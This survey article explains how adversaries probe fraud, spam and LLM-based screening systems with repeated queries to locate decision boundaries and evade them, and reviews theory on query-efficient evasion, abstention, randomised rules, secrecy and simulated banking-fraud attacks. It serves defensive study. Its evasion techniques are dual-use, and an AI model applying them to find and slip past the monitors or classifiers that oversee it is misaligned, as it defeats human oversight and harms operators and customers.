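# How adversaries probe automated screening systems to learn their limits

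## Screening systems and what their answers reveal

Adversarial probing is the practice of submitting cases to an automated screening system at least partly to find out what it will accept. Banks, social platforms, email providers and security firms handle far more payments, accounts, messages and files than people could check, so they use automated systems, called screeners here, to let each case through, block it or send it for review. Launderers, fraudsters, spammers and malware authors rarely know a screener's rules in advance. They can infer some of the rules because a screener has to respond to what people submit, and each response reveals a little about its limits.

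### From features to action

A screener first turns a case into features, measurable facts such as the amount of a payment, the age of an account or the number of links in a message. Hand-written rules or a statistical model trained on past cases combines the features into a score. The screener then compares the score with a threshold, and the result determines the action. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), which describes the platform's defences against abuse, gives a complete example. If a private message contains a link, one model scores how likely the sender is to be fake and another scores the link. When both scores exceed their thresholds, the message goes to the recipient's spam folder. Other policies in the same system block an action, demand an authentication challenge or disable the account.

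A screener's decision boundary separates the cases it accepts from those it rejects. The boundary is a point on a scale when the screener uses one feature, and a surface that nobody can draw when it uses hundreds.

Where an operator sets the threshold depends on which mistakes it prefers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that a threshold catches 90% of the fraud while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. The screener stops 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about eleven false positives (legitimate cases wrongly blocked or flagged) for every fraud it catches. A more lenient threshold would let most of those legitimate payments through, but also more of the fraud. Almost any screener that people will tolerate therefore accepts some bad cases, and the adversary tries to find out which.

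### What an adversary can observe

Feedback is anything the adversary can observe after submitting a case, and it comes in forms of very different quality.

| Feedback | What it reveals | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The case fell on the accepted side | Usually immediate | Fair; a later review can reverse it |
| Refusal | The case fell on the rejected side | Usually immediate | Good, though the cause may lie in the account's history and not in the case |
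| Stated reason | Which rule or feature mattered | Arrives with the refusal | Only as good as the match between the reason and the real cause |
| Delay | Possibly an extra check | Immediate | Poor; a busy server looks the same |
| Review or request for documents | No verdict, but perhaps that the case was borderline | Quick to start, slow to finish | Depends on how the operator picks cases for review |
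| Silence | Very little | Open-ended | Poor |
| Account closure | That something in the account's record looked bad | Often late | Certain as a fact, vague as to cause |

Much of the theory of probing assumes clear, immediate yes-or-no answers, an assumption that fits card payments badly. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that human investigators often examine suspicious transactions before anyone blocks a card. A payment can therefore go through and the card can still be blocked after an investigator reviews it, so a fraudster who counted the approval as a success has learned something false. Fraudsters also can't see some of the features that affect the score, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop terminal, which neither customers nor thieves normally know. The system also weighs each card's history,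 so the same purchase on two stolen cards can get different answers.

Honest users most need a reason for a refusal, but a reason also tells adversaries more than a bare refusal does. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff for software agents. An explained refusal lets a legitimate task recover but can show an attacker what to try next, while a silent one reveals little but leaves the legitimate user stuck. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience with abuse, recommends keeping feedback minimal, delaying it as long as possible and never returning detailed error codes or confidence values. Confidence values are especially revealing because they show an adversary whether each small change brings a case closer to the boundary, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only when the case crosses it.

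Review is harder to classify. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) treats a manual-review queue, a request for documents, an instruction to retry later and a wait for human approval as a single signal, called abstention, on the grounds that none of them gives a verdict to an adversary trying to locate the boundary. Grouping them this way works for proving theorems, but in practice a request for proof of income probably reveals more than placement in a review queue does, because it hints at the feature that triggered it.

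### Probing and the attacks it serves

A probe is a case that someone submits at least partly to learn how the screener responds. It can also serve another purpose, as when a spam message sent to test a filter gets through and reaches its recipient.

Probing is a way of getting information that several kinds of attack use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists "query access", the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, as a capability, and lists the attacks separately. Evasion means altering a bad case so that the model misjudges it. It does not require probing, since a fraudster could learn the limit from a corrupt employee. Poisoning means corrupting the data or the model during training so that the boundary moves, as spammers attempt when they report their own mail as "not spam" in bulk. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning less pressing in payment fraud, where even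 many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter, although frequent retraining on recent data could make it easier.

Model extraction, or copying a model, relies most heavily on probing. The adversary collects the screener's answers to many probes and trains a surrogate model to give the same answers. The adversary can then continue the trial and error on their own computer, where the defender has no log of it.

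Gaikwad also divides adversaries by what they know. A learning adversary probes to find the decision boundary, while a gaming adversary already knows it and looks for an accepted case close to it, such as the largest suspicious transfer that will still go through. The same person can be both at different times, but the distinction matters because a response rule that hinders one type may help the other.

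Probes also differ in what they cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, define a flagged query as one that the classifier labels as bad, whatever the truth of the matter: a photograph of a puppy counts as flagged if the filter takes it for pornography. A flagged probe can cost the adversary the account, the card or the internet address behind it, while an unflagged one costs next to nothing. They write the total as

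cost = (all probes × base cost) + (flagged probes × cost of a flag),

with the second price far above the first. Earlier research had mostly counted probes as if they all cost the same.

The query budget is the number of probes an adversary can make before running out of money, accounts or time. Posting limits allow many probes. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that one account on X can post up to 2,400 times a day. The limit on flagged probes is much lower because they can alert the defender. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of laboratory attacks, argues that even a few hundred are plenty to do so. In payment fraud, the budget is small from the start because the adversary first has to obtain a stolen or cloned card.

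### The adversarial cycle

Attackers and defenders both adapt as the probing continues. Stein and colleagues describe the contest as a loop with four phases, which they name Attack, Detect, Defense and Mutate.

During the Attack phase, the abuse runs unnoticed, limited only by the attacker's resources and the rate limits that apply to everyone. Detect begins when the defender notices, but the abuse continues while the defender trains a model or gathers patterns to block. The attacker controls both phases. In Defense, the response is live and the attack no longer works, though the attacker may not have realised it yet. Mutate begins when the attacker does realise, and lasts until an altered version gets through and the cycle restarts. The defender controls Defense and Mutate, in the sense that the attacker earns nothing while they last.

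Each side wants to lengthen the phases it controls and shorten the others. Better user reports and anomaly detection shorten the Attack phase, and faster model building shortens the Detect phase. Stein and colleagues would trade accuracy for speed in the Detect phase, preferring a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

Attackers probe mainly during the Defense and Mutate phases of the loop. An attacker must find out that the old method has stopped working before leaving Defense, and must find out which new method works before leaving Mutate. The defender can prolong Defense by obscuring the response, for example by letting a suspected phisher go on seeing messages that nobody else receives. The defender can prolong Mutate by relying on features that are harder to change than a message's wording, such as the internet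 addresses it comes from, since sending from a fresh set of addresses takes a network of hijacked computers or proxies.

### Screeners that read and write

A screening agent is a screener built on a language model. It reads evidence, may call tools or ask questions, and reasons in writing to reach a verdict. A rule set checks listed conditions, and a conventional classifier uses features that engineers chose beforehand, while an agent can read an invoice, a customer's explanation or a lending policy as ordinary prose. This removes some of the usual ways to probe a screener, since two cover stories have no obvious halfway point to test, as two amounts do. It may also give adversaries new ways to probe, because the agent's questions show what it found missing and its written reasons may show what it found wrong.

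In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), each model had to return "APPROVE" or "DENY" with one sentence naming the criteria behind the decision. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model chooses its words partly at random. The same case can therefore, in principle, get different verdicts on different days even if the rules haven't changed.

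How often that happens depends on the system. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that extracted rules from lending policies very consistently across repeated runs, though its later checks on applications occasionally produced false positives. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of conversational banking agents against adaptive fraud, makes reliability across repeated trials one of its research questions. That seems right, since no agent should be assumed consistent or inconsistent without measurement.

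The language model may also have less influence on decisions than it appears to. Operators often surround it with a harness, a set of fixed rules that limit which decisions it can make alone. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examines a pipeline for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions in which a language model receives a risk score from a separate detector. One model, from the Llama family, flagged no cases when the researchers set that score at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and every case at 0.7, so it behaved almost like a simple threshold on the score. A fixed gate then rejected almost all of the model's flags, and an override based on the wallet settled the remaining cases. Someone probing this pipeline would mostly learn about its conventional rules.

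### One limit between 0 and 1

The simplest case shows how quickly an adversary can learn a filter's limit from its answers. Gaikwad describes a fraud filter that takes a single number between 0 and 1 and accepts anything below a hidden limit. Suppose the limit is 0.30, every answer is truthful and immediate, and the adversary wants to know the limit to within 0.01.

Suppose a filter's limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The adversary tries 0.5 and is refused, then tries 0.25 and succeeds, so the limit must lie between the two. Probes at 0.375 and 0.3125 fail, 0.28125 and 0.296875 succeed, and 0.3046875 fails. After these seven answers, the limit lies between about 0.297 and 0.305. Each answer halves the remaining gap, so *n* answers shrink it to 1/2ⁿ of its original width. Seven more probes would make the estimate over a hundred times more precise, since 2⁷ is 128.

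Delaying each answer makes the search take longer, though it still needs only seven probes. Each probe depends on the answer before it, so a one-day wait turns the search into a week. An adversary can shorten the search by sending probes in batches. Nine evenly spaced probes sent together cut the gap to a tenth, and nine more cut it to a hundredth, for a total of 18 probes in two days. Delay hinders the adversary more if the limit moves in the meantime, as it may in fraud detection, where models adapt to customers' changing habits. A week of careful probing may then produce an accurate measurement of a limit that has since changed.

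Wrong answers hinder an adversary much more than missing ones. If the filter withholds its answer at random 30% of the time, the adversary tries again, and the expected number of probes rises from 7 to 7/0.7, or 10. But a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. With a 10% chance of error on each answer, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises that to about 94%, but takes 35 probes. This assumes that the errors are independent, since repeating a question doesn't help if the filter makes the same mistake every time.

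Withholding answers only near the limit can help or hinder the adversary, depending on how wide the withheld band is. If the filter refers everything within 0.005 of the limit to manual review, a single referral ends the search, because it places the limit inside a window 0.01 wide. If the filter refers everything within 0.15, the adversary's later probes all go to review, and the adversary can't locate the limit precisely without finding the band's exact edges. The wider band also stops a gaming adversary who needs an accepted case within 0.15 of the limit, since the filter never accepts one there.

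Losing an account after each refusal changes which search method is best. Halving is refused about half the time on average, and four times out of seven in the example above, so the adversary loses three or four accounts. With only one account to lose, the safe method is to start low and climb in steps of 0.01 until the first refusal, which can take 100 probes. Debenedetti and colleagues show that with two accounts to lose, about 20 probes are enough. The adversary climbs in steps of 0.1 until the first refusal, then goes back one step and climbs in steps of 0.01. To compare the methods, their formula counts each lost account as a number of ordinary probes. If we take the worst case for the two climbing methods and the average for halving, halving is best when that number is below about nine, the two-account climb is best between roughly nine and 80, and the one-account climb is best above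 that.

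## Theory: how many attempts it takes to find a limit

Seven probes can locate a limit on a scale from 0 to 1, but most screeners combine many features, and an adversary rarely needs to know the whole boundary. A spammer, for example, needs only one message that gets through and still sells the product. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines this problem precisely. The adversary starts with an ideal case that the filter blocks, and every change makes it less useful. The problem is to determine how many probes the adversary needs to find the accepted case that loses the least usefulness.

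Earlier work had assumed an adversary who knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's adversary starts with only one blocked case and one accepted case, can submit any other case, and gets a yes-or-no answer. The price of a case is a weighted sum of its differences from the ideal:

cost = a₁·|change in feature 1| + a₂·|change in feature 2| + …

Each *a* measures how much changing that feature by one unit hurts the adversary. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would hurt much more than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek count an attack as efficient if the number of probes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, chiefly the number of features. This is called polynomial growth. Under exponential growth, each added feature multiplies the number of probes.

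### Linear filters

A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the case if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. If the features vary continuously, the adversary needs to change only one of them. Suppose a blocked case is 6 points over the threshold and three features can bring it down. Changing the first by one unit removes 4 points and takes an effort of 2, changing the second removes 3 points and takes an effort of 1, and changing the third removes 1 point and takes an effort of 1. Reaching the threshold takes a total effort of 3 with the first feature, 2 with the second and 6 with the third. Any combination of features would take more effort than changing the second alone, because the second removes the most points per unit of effort.

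The adversary uses probes to learn which feature that is. It starts from the blocked case and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted one. The verdict must change at some point, and finding that point takes at most one probe per feature. From a case beside the boundary, the adversary then runs a binary search along each of the other features to learn how much it counts. The number of probes per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so Lowd and Meek could prove that the adversary can efficiently find an accepted case whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

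Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. Their algorithm doesn't need that answer. It starts from an accepted message and keeps undoing changes, or swapping two changes for one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, an adversary who knows little about the filter can get a message accepted with at most twice as many changes as someone who has its code would need.

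To see how efficient the search was in practice, they tried it on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and each was set to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer worked from a list of 23,000 English words or from one of two lists of 1,000. The median result had an adversarial cost at most 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. With the long list, the median search took 261,000 probes against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With the short lists, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. The longest search of all took about 6.5 million probes.

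X lets one account post 2,400 messages a day. At that rate, 261,000 probes would take 109 days and 9,000 would take just under four. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected a spammer's own knowledge to cut the number of probes significantly. They also left out the runs that couldn't start because no exchange of words between the two starting messages changed the verdict. This happened in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, though a real spammer could try a different pair of messages.

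### Searching without a map of the boundary

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to curved boundaries. Its theorems cover every screener whose blocked cases or accepted cases form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, as in a ball but not a crescent. These screeners include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

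The argument is simplest when the blocked set is convex. Let C be a limit on the total change an adversary makes to a case, measured by Lowd and Meek's weighted sum. The cases within this limit form a many-sided diamond, and each corner uses all of C to raise or lower a single feature. With D features, there are 2D corners. If the screener blocks them all, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked set is convex, so no case within the limit is accepted. If it accepts any corner, the adversary has found an accepted case with a total change of C. The adversary can therefore test whether C is enough with 2D probes, and can close in on the smallest sufficient change by repeatedly halving the search range.

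Suppose a screener uses 100 features, and the adversary knows that the accepted case closest to its ideal one is between 1 and 16 units away. It wants to find an accepted case whose distance is within 10% of that minimum. Five rounds are enough if each halves the range on a ratio scale. Each round takes at most 200 probes, for a total of at most 1,000. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100 probes, one for each feature.

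Their method never reconstructs the boundary, which would take exponentially many probes for convex sets in general. A defender therefore can't judge a screener's safety by how hard it is to copy, because an adversary may still find an accepted case close to the one they wanted to submit.

A polynomial number of probes can still be impractically large. If the accepted set is the convex one, testing the corners is not enough, because the accepted region may touch the diamond in the middle of a face. The algorithm for this case samples points at random and cuts away parts of the space, and the number of probes it needs grows roughly as D⁵. For 100 features, that is ten billion probes, before constant factors.

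How the adversary measures changes matters just as much. In a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), the same group considered straight-line distance, which counts many small changes as less than one big change of the same total size. The region within a given distance is then a ball, which has no corners. If the blocked set is convex, the number of probes needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features and a 10% margin, their lower bound is about 10³⁷ probes. They regard the weighted sum of changes as the natural measure for email, so this result offers little reassurance about spam filters.

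### Which cases to send to review

These results assume that every probe gets a verdict. Gaikwad adds abstention as a third answer and asks which cases the screener should withhold a verdict on. The operator commits to a rule in advance, and the adversary knows the rule but may not know the boundary. Acceptances and refusals must be truthful. The abstention budget, α, is the largest share of ordinary traffic that may go without a verdict. An adversary who picks unusual cases can meet abstentions more often than that.

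Gaikwad compares two rules. Under random abstention, the screener withholds its verdict with probability α whatever the case. Under boundary abstention, it withholds the verdict on every case within a distance δ of the boundary, with δ set so that a share α of ordinary traffic falls inside that band. A learning adversary who wants a good copy of the boundary then needs roughly this many probes:

- random abstention: d · θ · log(1/ε) / (1 − α)
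- boundary abstention: d · log(1/ε)

Here ε is the share of ordinary traffic on which the adversary's copy may disagree with the screener. The letter d stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the screener's type of rule is. It is the largest number of cases that rules of that type can sort in every possible way. For a linear rule, it is the number of features plus one. The factor 1 − α is the share of probes that get a verdict.

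The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how slowly verdicts narrow down the possible boundaries, and ranges from 1 to 1/ε. It is low when each verdict rules out a good share of the remaining candidates, as on the scale from 0 to 1, and high when the candidates differ only on rare, scattered cases, so that most verdicts rule out almost none. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, then with d = 10, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.3, the learner needs 66 probes under boundary abstention. Under random abstention, it needs 95 if θ is 1 and about 9,500 if θ is 100.

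#### A fraud filter that reviews 30% of transactions

Suppose Gaikwad's fraud filter, with its limit still at 0.30, now abstains on 30% of traffic, and ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gaming adversary tries to get a score of 0.29 accepted. Under random abstention, each try has a 70% chance of success, so the adversary needs 1.4 tries on average and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Under boundary abstention, the filter sends every score between 0.15 and 0.45 to review, so a score of 0.29 never gets through.

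Boundary abstention helps a learning adversary because a review shows that the limit is close, while a random abstention reveals nothing. If the adversary can only watch what happens to ordinary transactions, it needs on the order of 100 of them to find the limit to within 0.01 under random abstention. Gaikwad points out that a single feature makes random abstention look better than it is. An adversary who chooses the scores can run the halving search on verdicts alone and do about equally well under either rule.

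Gaikwad's count for boundary abstention holds only if δ is about as small as the precision the adversary wants. A 30% budget sets δ to 0.15 here, which is far too large. The adversary could instead find both edges of the band, using about seven probes for each, and take the midpoint, but this doesn't work if the edges are blurred.

Many adversaries would settle for the highest score that gets through without review. That score is now just under 0.15, and they can find it with about seven probes. Boundary abstention has in effect halved the automatic limit, but honest customers who score between 0.15 and 0.30 now have to wait for review.

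#### How far the gap extends

With θ at its maximum, the two counts differ by a factor of about 1/ε, but this gap probably does not apply to an adversary who can compose any case. Gaikwad's proof for boundary abstention assumes that the adversary can search along d known directions and that the verdict changes only once in each. Each verdict halves the remaining range, and an abstention ends the search in that direction. But the adversary could also halve the range under random abstention, by repeating an attempt whenever the screener withholds a verdict, for a total of about d · log(1/ε)/(1 − α) attempts. Lowd and Meek's search against linear filters works much like this.

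The proof of the higher count assumes that probes seldom hit the decisive cases. That is reasonable for probes drawn from ordinary traffic, but elsewhere the paper allows the adversary to submit anything. The gap between the two counts therefore seems well supported for an adversary limited to the cases at hand, such as a stock of genuine documents, but poorly supported for one who can set every feature at will. Gaikwad says the two counts match, up to constants, for linear classifiers when ordinary traffic follows a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve.

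#### Mixing the two rules

An operator can also mix the rules, using random abstention on a share λ of cases and boundary abstention on the rest. A gaming adversary near the limit then succeeds only when the random rule applies and the system returns a verdict, which takes 1/(λ(1 − α)) tries on average. The table uses the same values as before, with θ at its worst case of 100.

| Share of random abstention (λ) | Average tries for a gaming adversary | Approximate probes for a learning adversary |
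|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never succeeds | 66 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 950 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9,500 |

The number of attempts the learner needs rises steeply only when nearly all abstention is random, and by then gaming is easy. If the operator's main worry is gaming, a small random share looks more useful, since 14 attempts just under the limit may be enough to lose an account, but it isn't clear why that operator would want any random share when it adds so few attempts.

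### What the screener discloses with its verdict

Gaikwad tested the theory on seven tasks, including income prediction, image recognition and toxic comment detection. The revealing signal in these tests was a counterfactual rather than an abstention. With each verdict, the screener disclosed the nearest case that would have received the opposite verdict. For example, a lender might tell an applicant how much more income would have secured the loan. A counterfactual reveals more than a review does because it gives the direction of the boundary as well as its distance.

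In each task, the screener was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, and the adversary trained a surrogate model on the screener's answers to randomly chosen probes. To get the surrogate's disagreement with the screener down to 2%, an adversary who saw only verdicts needed about five times as many probes as one who also saw counterfactuals on the easiest tasks, and 200 times as many on two of the text tasks.

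The 200-fold figure comes from the comparison with random probing, although the abstract presents it as a comparison with a published attack. Gaikwad ran the published attack, ActiveThief, only on the income data. ActiveThief picks the probes that its surrogate classifies with the least confidence. After 1,000 probes, the surrogate disagreed with the screener on 2.4% of cases with random probing, 0.6% with ActiveThief and 0.1% with counterfactuals. In the range Gaikwad considers practical, counterfactuals therefore gave a three- to sixfold advantage over a competent adversary without them, which is still large enough to matter wherever an operator has to explain refusals.

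A separate simulation of gaming on two of the tasks matched the theory's predictions exactly. With up to 50 attempts, the adversary succeeded in every trial under random abstention and in none under boundary abstention. Gaikwad set the review band to cover every case the adversary was allowed to try, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than it tests the defence.

Confidence scores can reveal even more than counterfactuals. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on commercial prediction services. A logistic regression on *n* features has *n* + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact confidence score supplies one equation, so *n* + 1 probes are enough to solve for the whole model. Without the scores, other attacks still copied the models but needed up to 100 times as many probes.

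### Screening at random

Besides abstaining from some verdicts, an operator can vary the rule to make its verdicts harder to predict. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first show why a fixed rule is hard to keep hidden. If an operator can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an adversary can efficiently learn the same rule from its verdicts on similar examples. The adversary's task is easier because a rule that matches those verdicts certainly exists, while the operator may have no available rule that matches the real world.

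An operator can limit how accurately an adversary copies a screening system by switching at random between two rules. Let Δ be the share of cases on which the rules disagree, and let p be the probability of using the first. Even with unlimited observations, the adversary's best copy is wrong on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of cases. If the rules disagree on 10% of cases and the operator uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong on 5% of cases.

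Choosing between two rules at random gives the operator only limited protection. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of a targeted attack, the adversary crafts a case to beat one of the two rules. The attack always works if the screener uses that rule, and it usually works against the other rule too, because the two mostly agree. The operator's best defence is to use each rule half the time, however accurate each one is. This limits the adversary's success rate to 1 − Δ/2, or 95% in the example. Randomising helps even less when the rules are more accurate, because two rules that are each wrong on 2% of cases can disagree on at most 4%, which leaves the adversary a success rate of at least 98%. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, the operator usually does best by always using the more accurate rule.

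Vorobeychik and Li saw the same limit in tests on the Enron email collection. They trained two filters on separate halves of the features and switched between them evenly. The switching made the adversary's copies much worse when the filters had little training data, but the effect shrank as training data increased and the filters' outputs became more alike.

Randomising the threshold of a single rule looks more promising. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý and colleagues (2014) found that randomising pushes a rational attacker towards less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected loss. The usual method uses the single threshold with the lowest expected loss from errors, but they argue that this is optimal only if nobody is actively avoiding detection.

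Suppose a filter blocks payments above $250, and a fraudster who knows the limit sends payments just under it. If the limit is instead equally likely to be $200 or $300, a payment just under $300 succeeds half the time and brings in about $150 on average, while one just under $200 always succeeds. The fraudster therefore sends payments just under $200, although the average limit is still $250.

The example assumes that the fraudster loses something when a payment is refused. If the fraudster can retry without penalty, a payment just under $300 gets through after two attempts on average, so randomising has raised the effective limit. Retrying also weakens random abstention as a defence against gaming. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) also derives a form of random threshold, using a later game-theoretic model in which the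 operator can learn the best screener while using it, with very little loss.

### When secrecy backfires

Many operators keep their rules secret. The main theory of the alternative, publishing the rule and expecting everyone to adapt to it, comes from a 2016 paper on strategic classification by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since rules leak and outsiders can learn them from outcomes. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues asked what happens when an operator prepares for people to adapt to its rule but keeps the rule secret anyway.

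Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 50, and any applicant can add up to 20 points through cosmetic steps, such as holding several credit cards, that don't affect whether they repay. If the lender publishes its rule, it sets the bar at 70. Everyone who starts at 50 or above can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is correct, though many qualified applicants have to make pointless changes to get approved.

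Now the lender keeps the bar secret, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 69. Those who start between 50 and 69 climb to 69 and stop, and those who start between 69 and 70 see no need to climb. The lender refuses every qualified applicant who started below 70, because their guess was one point too low. A guess of 71 would have hurt only those who started between 50 and 51, who would have thought the bar out of reach.

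Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the screener's error rate when its rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is published. They prove that the price is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants larger than twice the published rule's error rate. Every such change turns an approval into a refusal. A refusal corrects a mistake only if the published rule would have wrongly approved the applicant, so corrections can't outnumber the published rule's errors. If there are more than twice as many changes as errors, over half of the changes are new mistakes, and secrecy raises the error rate.

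Secrecy therefore helps a screener when most of the people it turns away are unqualified, and Ghalme and colleagues found examples where it did. Payment fraud probably fits this condition better than lending does, because few honest cardholders study how to make their purchases look honest. The lender also does badly partly because it sets a high bar meant for informed applicants and then keeps them uninformed. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a screener could allow for applicants' mistaken guesses if it could predict them, but an operator that keeps its rule secret usually can't see what people believe the rule to be.

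They measured the effect on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, using simulated applicants who learned from samples of other people's results. Secrecy lowered the screener's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small. The reduction was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 observations. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were rejected when they had little information.

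Prosper's records also include a social network, so the researchers could follow individual users. One user would have got a loan on her real features, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she made misguided changes to her features and was refused. The researchers modelled the applicants' behaviour, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real borrowers. It is easier to believe that the harm falls more on honest applicants than on fraud rings, because a ring can pool thousands of results, while an honest applicant may know only a handful of people who have applied.

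### Where the assumptions fail

Nelson and colleagues assume that the screener doesn't change during the search, and Lowd and Meek ask whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful tomorrow. The answer depends on how fast the boundary moves compared with the search. If a limit drifts by 0.002 a day, the result of a week-long search can be off by 0.014, while a one-minute search has almost no error from drift. Gaikwad leaves open whether a rule that changes in response to past probes could protect against both gaming and learning, and has no evidence either way.

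**Free probes.** Counting every probe equally hides how many are refused, and each refusal could lose the adversary an account. In the 100-feature example, ruling out a price too low to get anything accepted takes 200 probes, and the screener blocks every one. Nelson and colleagues note that starting from the desired attack makes the adversary's intentions easier to infer, but they set aside the risk of discovery because they wanted to study the best possible attack.

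**Truthful answers.** Gaikwad allows the screener to withhold an answer but not to give a false one, and Nelson and colleagues assume that the same case always gets the same verdict. In practice, answers can mislead unintentionally, as when a bank approves a payment and later blocks the card. Lowd and Meek left noisy filters as an open question. Deliberately false answers would also harm the operator, since a false acceptance lets a bad case through and a false refusal may turn away a customer.

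**Known features.** The theorems assume the adversary can set each feature directly, but a spammer writes an email and the filter computes the features. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to work backwards from features to a message that would produce them. Lowd and Meek's test offers some evidence that partial knowledge of the features is enough, since their spammer could use at most 23,000 of about 290,000 features and usually still found a message that passed the filter with few changes. Gaikwad's text tasks are less informative on this point because the adversary has the same language model that the screener uses to turn text into numbers, and Gaikwad doesn't know whether the results would hold with a different one.

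In the theory, an adversary can combine answers from any number of accounts, but the screener has no way to combine the probes those accounts send. Gaikwad cites a case from February 2026 in which Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three competing laboratories that were copying the models' abilities. The exchanges came through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. In a case like this, each account's activity may look unremarkable even though the combined record is enough to train a copy.

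Under boundary abstention, 30% of ordinary cases go to review. A learning adversary's probes go to review far more often because they cluster near the boundary. An operator that can connect the adversary's accounts can use this higher review rate as evidence of probing, which the theorems don't take into account. The adversary can lower the rate only by submitting cases that reveal less.

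## Laboratory tests of probing and of detecting it

Most experiments on probing use photographs, which suit the theory well. The attacker can change each pixel separately, and the classifier assesses each picture on its own, so a rejection doesn't affect the next result. Payments have none of these properties. Until 2020, hardly anyone had tested whether the methods that fool image classifiers would also work on a bank's payment screening.

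### From pixels to payments

A customer who makes a transfer supplies only a few facts, such as the amount, the time and the recipient's account. The bank combines these with the customer's history, so its fraud detector mostly sees totals and averages, such as how many transfers the customer made in the past hour, how much they sent in 30 days, and how far this amount is from their usual one. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains why this defeats the usual evasion methods. Those methods adjust the totals and averages directly to find a set that the classifier would accept, but there may be no real transfer that produces that set, since a transfer of €900, for example, cannot leave the day's total at €400.

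They also tested the image methods without this obstacle, by simulating an insider who could write totals and averages straight into the bank's system. Two of the three methods fooled the model they attacked in 98% and 99% of cases, and the third in 12%. Only 9% to 16% of the altered transactions also fooled a different model, so even this insider would have needed a very good copy of the detector.

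Each transfer accepted during the attack also raises the customer's recent transfer count and total. Because the detector uses these figures, it may classify a second, identical transfer differently.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that fraudsters have an easier task than image attackers in one respect. An altered photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but a fraudulent payment only has to pass the automatic check, because investigators see only a few suspicious payments. They add that fraudsters can't practise with thousands of test queries first, as image attackers can, because every probe is a real attempt at fraud.

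### Four simulated attacks

Carminati and colleagues worked at the Politecnico di Milano. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), also from the Politecnico, later extended the attack to detectors that retrain on new data. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), from Sony, adapted three image attacks to customer records. FRAUD-RLA deals with card payments.

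| Study | Data | What the attacker had | Feedback and attempts | Attempts accepted | Least realistic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues | About 470,000 real transfers from one bank, plus synthetic frauds | Bank data and at least a month of each victim's history | None from the bank's detector; 5 to 20 planned transfers per victim | 45–100% | A thief holds a bank's transaction records |
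| Cartella and colleagues | 1,000 German loan applications | The training data | The model's answer after every change; no stated limit | 100% in the laboratory; 6 of 44 on a live system | Rejected borrowers stand in for fraudsters |
| Paladini and colleagues | About 475,000 transfers, with mostly synthetic frauds | Older bank data and some of each victim's history | Acceptance or a frozen account, for 30 victims over two months | 49–83% | Victims never report the missing money |
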